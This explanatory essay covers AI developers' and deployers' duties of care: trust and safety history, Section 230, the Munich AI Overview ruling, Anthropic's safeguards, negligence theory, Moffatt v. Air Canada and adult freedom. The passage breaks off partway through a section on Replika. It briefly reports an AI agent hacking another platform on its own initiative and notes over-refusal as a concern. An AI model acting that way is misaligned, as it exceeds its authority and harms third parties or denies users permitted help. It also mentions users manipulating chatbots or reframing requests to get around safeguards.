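# Trust and safety as a duty of AI developers: assessing harm to users and to public trust

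## What trust and safety means for language model companies

Internet companies use the term "trust and safety" for the policies, teams and tools they use to protect people from harm done through their products. The term comes from online shopping, spread to social media, and now also covers work at companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write text of their own. Trust and safety staff at these companies write the rules for their products, help test them before release, watch for abuse, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. People disagree about how much of this work a company is obliged to do and how much it may leave to its users, market pressure or the courts.

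### From auction sites to chatbots

In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues name the auction site eBay as a prominent early user of the phrase "trust and safety". In 1999 eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. In 2002 it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team meant to spot fraud before money changed hands. "Trust" meant trust among eBay's users and between those users and the company, and "safety" meant keeping users safe.

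eBay never held the goods. Boyd (2002), in *In Community We Trust*, studied the site when it had 42.4 million registered users and described it as only a venue: a buyer sent money to a stranger for something they had seen in a photograph. eBay's main answer to that risk was a public feedback record for every member, plus advice to be careful. If a vase never arrived, the seller had cheated the buyer, and any complaint against eBay was about how it ran the place where this happened.

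Social media kept that arrangement and made it much bigger. Almost no technology company had a dedicated team for this work before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the field's professional association. Then Myspace, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter filled up with public posts, and somebody had to decide which ones stayed. By the mid-2010s the biggest platforms had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026). Since then, they write, companies have fired trust and safety staff and turned what remains towards legal compliance. Jackson (2025), writing about their research before it came out, saw "a sense of crisis but little consensus about what to do". Language model companies took over the field's methods, though its own members disagree about how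 well it is doing.

American law also developed around the idea of an online service as a venue. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields a service from liability for what other people post on it, while leaving the service free to moderate. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) notes that the rule rests on the assumption that a platform hosts what its users post.

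Chatbots differ from social media platforms because the company's own product writes the words. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, explains that Facebook had to decide whether content should stay up or come down. With a chatbot "there is no post to take down", only a response under construction, and the company has to decide what that response should be. Moderators also lose a good deal of evidence. They used to catch coordinated abuse by the speed and pattern with which people reshared a post, but nobody reshares anything in a private conversation with a model. Potapov's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, written for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation, argues that this changes platforms' responsibility, because earlier platforms distributed content and generative ones create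 it, which makes them "part of the production process".

It is unclear how much responsibility a company bears for what its language model writes, since the user helps produce the text. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the legal problem. Section 230 covers only information from somebody else, and many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a case about the housing site Roommates.com, search tools that sorted listings by sex and sexual orientation counted as a contribution, but an open text box in which people described their ideal roommate did not, even though some of them wrote discriminatory things in it. A chatbot that invents an accusation found in none of its sources looks like the accusation's author. But one commentator argued in 2023 that ChatGPT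 produces nothing without a prompt and, much like a search engine, draws on other people's text when it answers. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested, in a paper quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), that courts may end up treating model and user as "some kind of co-creators".

Courts have recently leaned towards treating the company as an author. American judges have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in cases where plaintiffs allege that AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, had not claimed that protection in a lawsuit against it. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a German court in Munich went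 further in May 2026. It granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable after an AI Overview, a summary shown above its search results, wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. The court reasoned that an overview composes new assertions rather than listing links as a search engine does. Google responded that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026), an argument the court had already rejected.

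Saying that it only provided a platform is therefore no longer a complete defense for the company, although it isn't necessarily at fault whenever its model produces something harmful.

### Who is involved, and who gets hurt

The *developer* is the company that trains a model and decides how it behaves by default. The *deployer* is the organisation that makes the model available to users. If a bank builds its help chat on Anthropic's model, Claude, Anthropic is the developer and the bank is the deployer. Anthropic is both on Claude.ai, its own chat site.

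*Misuse* is the use of a model by someone who intends harm or breaks the company's rules. For example, a man might have a chatbot draft an email that appears to come from his neighbour's bank, in order to get the neighbour's password. *Unintended output* is a harmful response or action that neither the company nor the user intended. For example, a user might ask how long cooked rice keeps and get a wrong answer that leads to the family falling ill. Another example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, as when it encourages a user who describes a hopeless business plan.

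A language model company needs both trust and safety, which has dealt mostly with deliberate misuse, and responsible AI, which has historically dealt with harm from ordinary, well-meant use. Cryst and colleagues define trust and safety as the study of how people *abuse* the internet, which includes users cheating each other on eBay. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes responsible AI as working upstream, on the design of the model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) compares a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon or drop on their own foot. A user's intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time, the paper adds, so a company looking at a single conversation can't always tell misuse from accident.

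Two terms help describe blame and scale. A *foreseeable harm* is one that a reasonable company in the same position would have expected. *Exposure* is the number of people, conversations or uses that a given harm could affect. An error that occurs in one conversation in a million is very rare for any single user, but a product that handles a hundred million daily conversations will produce it about a hundred times a day.

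It also matters who or what suffers the damage, and the Munich case is useful here because it separates four things that people often run together:

- *User harm* is physical, psychological, financial or other damage to the person using the product. A reader who believed the overview and cancelled a subscription they valued would have suffered a small one.
- *Third-party harm* is damage to someone who is not a user. The publisher had not asked Google's model anything.
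- *Reputational harm* is the company's own loss of standing, in this case Google's.
- Loss of *public trust* is a fall in people's willingness to depend on AI products and their makers, whether or not those products deserve it. It could spread to Google's competitors, who had done nothing.

Any of these can occur without the others. Potapov gives the example of a criminal who uses a text generator to write sextortion messages, which threaten to release intimate images unless the victim pays. The victim never uses the product, and the wording may not trigger a content filter. If nobody traces the message to the tool, the company's reputation doesn't suffer. Conversely, a crude joke that spreads as a screenshot can badly embarrass a company without injuring anyone.

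The field's own literature makes it easy to confuse protecting users with protecting a company's reputation. TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* attributes the growth of trust and safety teams partly to companies realising that abuse erodes "both users' experiences and company reputations and profits". François and colleagues observe that where regulation is missing or still changing, reputational risk often remains a key motive for safety work. This is probably an accurate description of motives, but a team that works only to protect the company's reputation has little reason to look for sextortion victims.

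### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on them. She gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine and not on his goodwill towards them. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another's goodwill, so a person who trusts risks betrayal and not only disappointment.

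On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to convert ounces into grams relies on it as they rely on kitchen scales. Whether anyone can *trust* a chatbot in Baier's sense depends on whether it can have goodwill, which is an open question, though some users of companion chatbots clearly behave as if it can. It is easier to see how someone can trust the company, because it consists of people who can care, or fail to care, about its users. A user who learns that those people knew of a danger and kept quiet has grounds to feel betrayed. Public trust in the everyday sense includes both reliance on the product and trust in the company.

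*Trustworthiness* means the qualities that would make such trust deserved. Boyd's study of eBay shows how a company can work on both together. The feedback record gave buyers a reason to trust sellers, and it gave sellers a reason to be trustworthy, because bad feedback could put off future buyers. A reassuring badge might have produced trust without making sellers any more trustworthy. So a survey finding high public trust in AI does not establish that the products are safe, and a company can aim to raise trust without committing to deserve it.

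### The safeguards, in order

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of trust and safety work at a language model company. Because the company is describing its own practice and gives no figures on how often each step fails, the account is better evidence of what the steps are than of how well they work.

The sequence starts with a *usage policy*, the rules for what people may and may not do with Claude. Staff write it using a framework that sorts possible harms into kinds. Outside specialists in areas such as terrorism and mental health then test the policy with difficult prompts. Before the 2024 American election, Anthropic did such testing with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to examine when Claude might give out-of-date voting information, and put up a banner that sent people to a better source.

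In the next stage, *training*, the safeguards staff and the teams that fine-tune the model (train it further to shape its behaviour) discuss which traits it should have. When the safeguards staff find a recurring fault, they can ask for a change to the reward model, the program that scores responses during training. Anthropic consulted ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, about conversations on self-harm, and says it wanted Claude to handle these with some nuance and not simply decline them. It was trying to avoid *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

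*Testing before release* includes safety evaluations, which check whether the model follows the usage policy. The test cases include clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade the responses, and people check the grading. For cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic measures "uplift", roughly how much more a person could do with the model than without it. Bias evaluations compare responses to prompts from opposing political viewpoints, or to prompts that differ only in a detail such as the user's race.

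Anthropic says these evaluations signal whether a model needs further guardrails. It does not describe them as *launch-blocking tests*, which a model must pass before the company may release it. When testers found that a tool for operating a computer could help spammers, Anthropic built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts before launching the tool.

*Detection in use* at Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, which are versions of Claude that each look for one type of violation during a conversation. A separate system compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. Some abuse can only be seen across many messages. For example, ten thousand political comments from the same operator may be an influence campaign, even though each comment is innocuous on its own. To detect such cases, Anthropic summarises individual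 interactions and analyses the summaries together. Investigators also look outside the company, for instance on hacker forums.

*Enforcement* starts with small steps. If a classifier flags a likely request for malware, the system can steer the response by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing directions that the model receives along with the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops the response altogether. The developer can also warn users who repeatedly violate its rules and close accounts for severe violations. The most serious step is referral to the police, which online platforms use where they see an imminent risk to life.

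Other companies' published policies have much the same outline. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) cites earlier research which found that generative AI products typically combine bans on certain inputs and outputs, automatic and human detection, training to refuse, and action against users who break the rules. Social media companies with AI tools inside their platforms add rules about posting the output to other users, which wouldn't apply to a standalone chatbot because it has no feed. According to Forum AI, most teams show the user a response while they are still checking it, because they expect most responses to be fine. Forum AI wants companies to put most of their effort into training instead of filtering inputs and outputs. This is a reasonable position, though the firm sells evaluations that support training.

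The largest difference is with developers that publish their model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Such a developer can write a policy, train the model carefully and test it before release, but afterwards it can't monitor conversations on other people's machines or close their accounts. François and colleagues point out that most closed models reach other companies with some filters already built in, while a deployer that builds on an open model may have to find and add its own. They see safety as at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model, so the deployer has a larger share of the work. When the person running the model is also the one misusing it, as with the custom abuse generators that Potapov describes, nobody does the deployer's share.

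Some people place the duty on developers and deployers, arguing that these companies choose how the product behaves and can prevent harm that nobody else can see. Others hold users responsible, arguing that adults decide what to ask and what to do with the answer, and that they lose something when a company decides for them. Some would rely on reputation and competition, because they expect customers to abandon products that hurt people. Others want courts and regulators to have the power to make a company pay or change, because they doubt that it will judge its own conduct strictly enough.

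## The case for a duty on developers and deployers

The argument that companies owe people protection from harm done through their models draws on negligence law, business ethics and the philosophy of trust. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone who creates a risk to other people owes them reasonable care. How much care depends on how easily they can foresee the harm, how cheaply they can prevent it compared with everyone else, how much they gain from the activity, and how far they have encouraged people to depend on them.
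2. Developers and deployers create risks to users and third parties when they release language models.
3. They can foresee many of the harms that result.
4. They can often prevent those harms at a lower cost than users, victims or the state could.
5. They profit from releasing the models.
6. They invite people to trust them.

Conclusion: developers and deployers owe users and third parties a substantial degree of care.

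The duty is to take reasonable care, so a company isn't to blame for every harmful response. This conclusion doesn't settle who should enforce the duty, since a company can have a duty that no court will enforce.

### The four grounds

Foreseeability has a long history in law. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), which OpenAI funded, quotes *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case behind modern negligence law. The case held that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone so directly affected by their actions that they ought to have that person in mind. A neighbour needn't be a customer, so the idea covers the victim of a scam email as well as the person who reads a chatbot's medical advice. It also means that a lack of intent is not a complete excuse. But foresight alone doesn't create a duty. An epidemiologist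 can foresee next winter's flu without owing a duty to the people who catch it. The company must also have helped to create the risk and been able to act differently.

A developer with the power to prevent a harm could have acted differently. Legal scholars use Guido Calabresi's term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party who can avoid an accident with the least expense and trouble. For language models, that party is often the developer. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that a model merges many people's judgments into one set of weights, so a flaw such as an ambiguous guideline reaches every deployment at once. By the same reasoning, a developer that hosts its model can fix the flaw once for everybody, whereas a million users would each have to learn to spot it.

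This ground also limits the duty. A user can check a train time more easily than a developer can guarantee it. Preventing harm can also make a model less useful. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), from a consultancy whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, warns that too many general restrictions on a model can spoil legitimate products, because what is harmful in one context may be acceptable in another. For example, a model that refuses to discuss lethal doses might protect a teenager but hamper a hospital's poisons unit.

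Profit bears on who should pay for harm, because it seems unfair for a company to keep the income from an activity while strangers bear the losses from its accidents. According to the Center for American Progress' *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), developers stood to make the most money from other companies that deploy their models, so it is hard for them to disclaim responsibility for those deployments. However, profit isn't evidence of fault, since a careful company can be very profitable. A company that loses money still owes its users the same care. Nor can a company cite its product's benefits as a reason not to address the harm. BSR explains that under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, positive effects don't offset a failure to respect people's rights.

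A company that invites trust owes its users something further. If a scheduling app malfunctions and makes you late for a meeting, Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be fitting to feel betrayed by the company behind it, whereas it wouldn't be fitting to feel betrayed by Kant if he had skipped his walk. Drawing on the philosopher Karen Jones, they describe a trustworthy party as one that is competent at the task, treats other people's reliance as a reason to do it properly, and reliably signals both. A company that advertises its chatbot as a knowledgeable companion signals competence and concern, so it owes users both. It may also wrong them by abruptly changing a product they have grown attached to, as many users of the companion app Replika complained in 2023. But the publisher in the Munich case had never trusted Google's overview with anything, so this part of the duty would not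 cover it. A company could also try to shrink this part of its duty by inviting less trust, for instance by labelling its chatbot "for entertainment only".

The case for a duty rests mainly on the foreseeability of harm and the power to prevent it, because these grounds apply to third parties as well as users and don't depend on how a company earns its money or words its advertising.

### Why poor testing can be a moral failing

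The duty is partly ethical and partly technical. The ethical part is working out what a company owes and to whom. For example, it owes more caution to a suicidal teenager than to a novelist researching a suicide scene. The company then needs technical work to find out whether its model can distinguish the two, and how often it stops doing so after two hundred messages, and to fix any failures.

Clatterbuck and colleagues use the example of car brakes. A driver who knows the brakes are bad and drives anyway is reckless, while one who has never had them inspected is negligent, even if they sincerely believe the car is fine. A developer that discovers its model encourages people to stop taking their medication, and releases it anyway, is like the reckless driver. A developer that never tested for this is like the negligent one. Its staff owed users that test, even if they are kind people who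 would be horrified by the result.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that coauthor Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is "bugs", the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable and therefore as nobody's fault. Some errors are unavoidable, but to judge whether a particular one was, we need a standard of care that sets out how much testing a competent developer would have done. Where the field has no agreed standard, it is hard to call any error a fault, which gives companies with poor testing a reason to prefer not having one.

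A test yields a failure rate, but somebody still has to make the ethical decision about whether that rate is acceptable. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to speeding, where 30 miles an hour over the limit is reckless and 15 is debatable. One failure in a hundred thousand conversations might be tolerable for recipes but not for questions about overdoses.

### Responsibility for foreseeable uses

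The argument is harder to make for misuse, because another person chose to do the harm. In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) consider an extreme case, in which a system built for civilians is used in a war. They argue that the developers bear *prima facie* responsibility for uses that were reasonably foreseeable, even if they never wanted the system used that way. This responsibility stands unless something removes it.

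Whether you are to blame for a harm depends on whether you could reasonably have foreseen it, not on whether you did. Two thought experiments support this. Suppose an evil being has built a machine that kills a random person if you ever take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you happen to do so, you have caused a death, but nobody could reasonably blame you. If you throw a rock at someone's head, however, you are to blame even if you refused to think about where it would land. If developers were responsible only for the harms they actually foresaw, they could reduce their responsibility by asking fewer questions.

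An obvious objection is that we don't blame a hammer manufacturer for a hammer attack, although such attacks are foreseeable. Trusilo and Danks reply that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can strengthen almost all of them. They mention researchers at a drug discovery company who used their own model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. This example shows how large the harm could be, but not why the maker of a general-purpose tool should be responsible for it.

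A better reply is that a developer that hosts its own model can do much more about misuse than a hammer maker can, although both can foresee it. Nobody can make a hammer that drives nails but can't be used to hit someone. The developer can train its model to decline certain requests, watch for repeated attempts and close the user's account.

What the developer can do also determines how it may discharge the responsibility. Trusilo and Danks propose three steps:

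- Before release, the developer compares what laypeople and experts can do with the system (say, college students and experienced military commanders) to see how far it raises an untrained person's abilities.
- It puts hidden marks in the model's weights and in its output, so that investigators can trace a harmful use back to the model.
- It monitors for conflict-related use, and governments set up a clearinghouse where companies can report what they find.

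They say these steps might reduce or remove the responsibility, but they give no test for how much is enough. When they wrote, they also knew of no existing watermark for model weights. They dismiss privacy objections to monitoring because companies already make money from user data, but that is a poor reason to collect more. Their argument is uncomfortable for developers that publish their weights, who can't monitor later use and so must meet nearly all of their responsibility before release.

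### The problem of many hands

Many people help make a language model. Some write the text it learns from, while others label data, set rating guidelines, design the product or write its standing instructions. *What's my role?* (2024) explains that when so many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult even in principle to determine who is responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the same problem between companies, each of which may answer only for the component it directly controls. They often can't see what the others did. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in the supply chain can add its own system prompt, and that deployers and users will often be unaware of other organisations' prompts.

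Much of the difficulty in assigning blame for a bad response concerns individuals. It may be hopeless to look for the one engineer or rater whose choice led to it, but the duty belongs to companies, and a company can be at fault for how it organised the work.

Someone still has to choose which company bears the duty. Cooper and colleagues help by separating blame from accountability. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, blame requires that someone caused a harm through a faulty action. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain itself to another, which can question, judge and perhaps penalise it. A society can decide in advance who has to explain themselves. It might choose a company that can explain what happened, or has the money to put it right, even if that company didn't directly cause the harm. Similarly, *What's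 my role?* proposes assigning responsibilities to particular roles while a safety-critical system is still under development. BSR wants victims to have a single point of contact when a remedy involves several companies, so that the companies can't keep passing responsibility to each other.

Assigning responsibility in advance can go badly wrong if it falls on whoever is weakest. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Federal investigators named the driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, though the head of their agency also cited Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors charged only the driver. *The Conscience Fallacy* borrows the researcher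 Madeleine Elish's term for this pattern, a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure. Terms of service that make users responsible for everything a chatbot writes could have the same effect.

### The responsibility gap

Even when we know which company made a model, it may be that nobody there chose the harmful response or could have predicted it. Philosophers, following Andreas Matthias, call this a *responsibility gap*. In Robert Sparrow's version of the argument, as Clatterbuck and colleagues present it, responsibility for an outcome caused by an autonomous system must fall on its developer, its user or the system itself. Sparrow argues that neither the developer nor the user can control what the system does, and that it makes no sense to hold the system morally responsible, so nobody is responsible.

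*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies this to chatbots that give personal advice. It calls the practical result "mutual deflection", in which everyone involved can cite the system's complexity to reduce their own share of the responsibility. Some users seem willing to blame the model itself. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people examples of manipulative chatbot responses and asked who was responsible. When a chatbot had posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it had listed academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. The sample was small and mostly young, and a poll can't settle a moral question.

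*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, so responsibility remains with human designers, deployers, users and institutions. This reply to Sparrow doesn't address the disputed point, which is whether the humans have enough control. Sparrow would accept that the models aren't appropriate subjects of responsibility, since his argument depends on it.

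Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer an answer from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who holds that people and an AI system often do together what the system "does". He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The adult clearly bears most or all of the responsibility. Nyholm treats two car crashes from 2016 in the same way. If the person in a self-steering Tesla had instructions to supervise it, that person may be accountable for the crash. When a Google car hit a bus, the person inside had no such job, and Google's engineers monitored and updated the car. Google was therefore at least partly responsible, and it said so. A company that trains a chatbot, monitors its use and keeps updating it is in much the same position as Google.

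A developer has a duty of care to reduce harmful responses if it can lower how often they occur, even if it can't predict the wording of any given response. It can run ten thousand test conversations, count how many contain dangerous advice, and retrain the model if there are too many. Similarly, a brewery can't say which bottle will be contaminated, but it can measure how often contamination happens and clean its pipes.

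This works less well for harms that no reasonable test would have revealed. The Microsoft-funded paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making payments. The user sets the goal and the agent works out the means, which can surprise everybody. The paper cites a July 2026 news report about an OpenAI agent that hacked another platform by itself. It also cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that perhaps most AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. It concludes that rules relying on human foresight may become increasingly unworkable.

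If they are right, part of the gap is real. The company would still have a duty to search seriously for dangers before release and to fix problems quickly afterwards, and once a failure has happened, it can't call the next one unforeseeable. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that denying a problem protects a company's reputation but delays the steps that would reduce the harm.

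### How the duty divides

Reed and colleagues describe an awkward split between knowledge and power. Developers know their model's limitations but not how people will use it. Deployers adapt the model to the settings where harm actually occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know best what they want the system for, and may know nothing about its flaws. The paper therefore proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. For a wellness app that runs on another company's model, the division might look like this:

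| Party | What it knows best | What it can change | Main share of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weaknesses | Training, default behaviour, safety tools | Test the model, repair general faults, tell deployers about the rest |
| Deployer | The app's purpose and customers | Instructions, filters, screen design | Test the app in its own setting, keep safeguards on, act on complaints |
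| User | Their own aims and circumstances | Prompts, and what they do with the response | Avoid misuse, check what they can reasonably check |

These shares overlap, so one party's failure doesn't excuse another's. BSR also grades companies' responsibilities after a harm by how they were involved. A company that caused the harm should stop it and provide a remedy. One that contributed, for example by enabling someone else to do it, should end its contribution, provide a remedy and use whatever influence it has over the others. A company linked to the harm only through a business relationship doesn't owe a remedy, but should consider helping or pressing those who do owe one. A developer that hid a known fault from the wellness app would have contributed to the harm. If the app's owner had secretly removed the safeguards, the developer might only be linked to it.

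Many deployers use a model that runs on the developer's computers, sending it prompts and receiving responses through an application programming interface (API). The developer runs the model and writes the contract, so it has a good deal of control, but it may have no contact with the app's users. In 2024 the Center for American Progress compared the policies of six large developers and found weaker safeguards in API deployments than in the developers' own chat products. For instance, Snapchat's My AI used OpenAI's technology, but when users reported a bad response in the app, the report went only to Snapchat, and OpenAI didn't require deployers to forward such reports. Only Microsoft reviewed deployers' requests to weaken its abuse monitoring.

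The think tank wanted reports to go to both companies, and it wanted safety tools to be on by default. Policies may have changed since then, but the reasoning still seems right. A developer can't fix failures it never hears about, and arranging not to hear about them is negligent in the same way as not having a car's brakes checked.

Developers' terms of service sometimes place the whole duty on users. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) shows that this is absurd, because if a model systematically defamed a public figure, the users who received the defamatory responses would be liable. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) divides the duty more plausibly. Users are responsible for how they prompt, developers must build robust systems that are honest about their limitations, and an institution that uses unverified output in important work is responsible for failing to check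 it.

### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, tested a deployer's duty to a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

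Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

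The rest of the decision was an ordinary negligence analysis. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The answer included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It never asked who had written the misleading sentence or whether anyone at the airline could have predicted it.

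The decision has limited weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024), sees it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It may not be a step at all, because the chatbot may well have been a simple scripted program. The airline gave no information about what kind it was, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The case also didn't test the duties of a developer, since the airline was the only company sued.

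Commentators disagree about whether a disclaimer, which the decision doesn't mention, would have changed the result. Clatterbuck and colleagues think a notice telling customers the chatbot might be wrong would probably have protected the airline legally but reduced their trust. The American legal magazine Business Law Today advises companies to warn consumers of an AI tool's limitations. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal had no terms to rule on. A contributor to the law scholars' mailing list, whose message appears in Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, asked whether such a term would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer.

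A disclaimer's legal effect probably depends on whether the customer could still reasonably believe the chatbot. In another case that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, a man manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into offering him a new Chevrolet for a dollar. The dealership didn't have to honour the offer, which he can hardly have taken seriously. Moffatt, however, received a specific, plausible statement of Air Canada's policy on its own website. A vague notice would have relied on customers to do the same double-checking that the tribunal had already refused to require, so it might have helped Air Canada less than the optimists think. It would have reduced the airline's moral responsibility even less. A disclaimer weakens the invitation to trust the chatbot, but the airline could still have foreseen that its chatbot might misstate a policy, and could have corrected the error far more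 easily than a grieving customer could have caught it.

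## The case for user responsibility and adult freedom

Moffatt wanted a correct answer and did nothing wrong, so it was easy to hold the airline responsible. The case for user responsibility starts from different users, such as a man who has a chatbot write a threatening letter, or a woman who asks it how to fast for ten days, knowing that fasting can be dangerous. The man chose the harmful use himself, and the woman is an adult risking only her own health. On this view, the company should leave it to the law to deal with the man and let the woman decide for herself. Supervising everybody would also hurt many people who have done nothing wrong.

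### General tools and the people who use them

John Stuart Mill discussed a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859), with the sale of poisons as his example. He thought it would be right to ban poison if people only bought it to commit murder. But people also buy it for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop them too. Mill preferred a warning label, since no buyer could object to knowing that the product was poisonous.

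People can use the same answer from a language model for good or harm. An explanation of how phishing emails work could help a fraudster, a bank's training department, or a pensioner who has just received a strange message. The user knows what the request is for and decides what to do with the answer, while the developer sees only the request. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, we normally treat that person, not whoever supplied the means, as the cause.

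Users also shape the answers they get. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* gives the example of someone who tells a model to "demonstrate" that a medical treatment works, asks for supporting references, and then presents the result as an objective review of the evidence. The model may have made this too easy, but the user chose the conclusion in advance and lied about how it was reached. Users who get around a model's safeguards by presenting a request as hypothetical or as research also have little basis for claiming that the chatbot misled them.

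Unlike a hammer maker, a developer that hosts its own model can prevent some of this misuse. Defenders of user responsibility can answer that the power to prevent harm doesn't always bring a duty to use it. A phone company could prevent some fraud by listening to calls, and few people think it should. This is a good argument against developers reading everybody's conversations, but a weaker one against models refusing requests, because a model, unlike a phone company, writes part of the conversation. Training a model to refuse to write threatening letters doesn't require the developer to listen in on anyone.

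### Adults and their own risks

Mill argued that society may restrict an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good isn't a sufficient reason. He was writing about governments and public opinion, and a chatbot's refusal to discuss fasting is a much milder interference than a fine. But a popular chatbot's defaults affect many people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). When a company decides what that many adults may ask about, its decision works more like a regulation than a cautious friend's refusal.

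Refusing to answer may not make people safer. An adult who has already decided to take a drug is better off knowing which medicines it reacts with, and if a chatbot won't tell them, they may take it anyway or turn to a worse source. This argument only covers information that helps someone reduce a risk, not a chatbot talking them into taking the drug.

Supervision intrudes on users' privacy, because a company can't police private conversations without examining them. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), argued that what people tell an AI deserves the same level of protection as what they tell a doctor or lawyer. People who expect somebody to read their questions may stop asking about their drinking or a violent husband. Their fear has some basis. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) reported that the company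 made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

### The dispute over Replika

OpenAI's staff were arguing about adult freedom two years before ChatGPT came out. In 2020, the companion app Replika was one of the companies using OpenAI's language model through its API. Replika's head of AI at the time told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their chatbots and that sexual conversations were common. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers examined it more closely.

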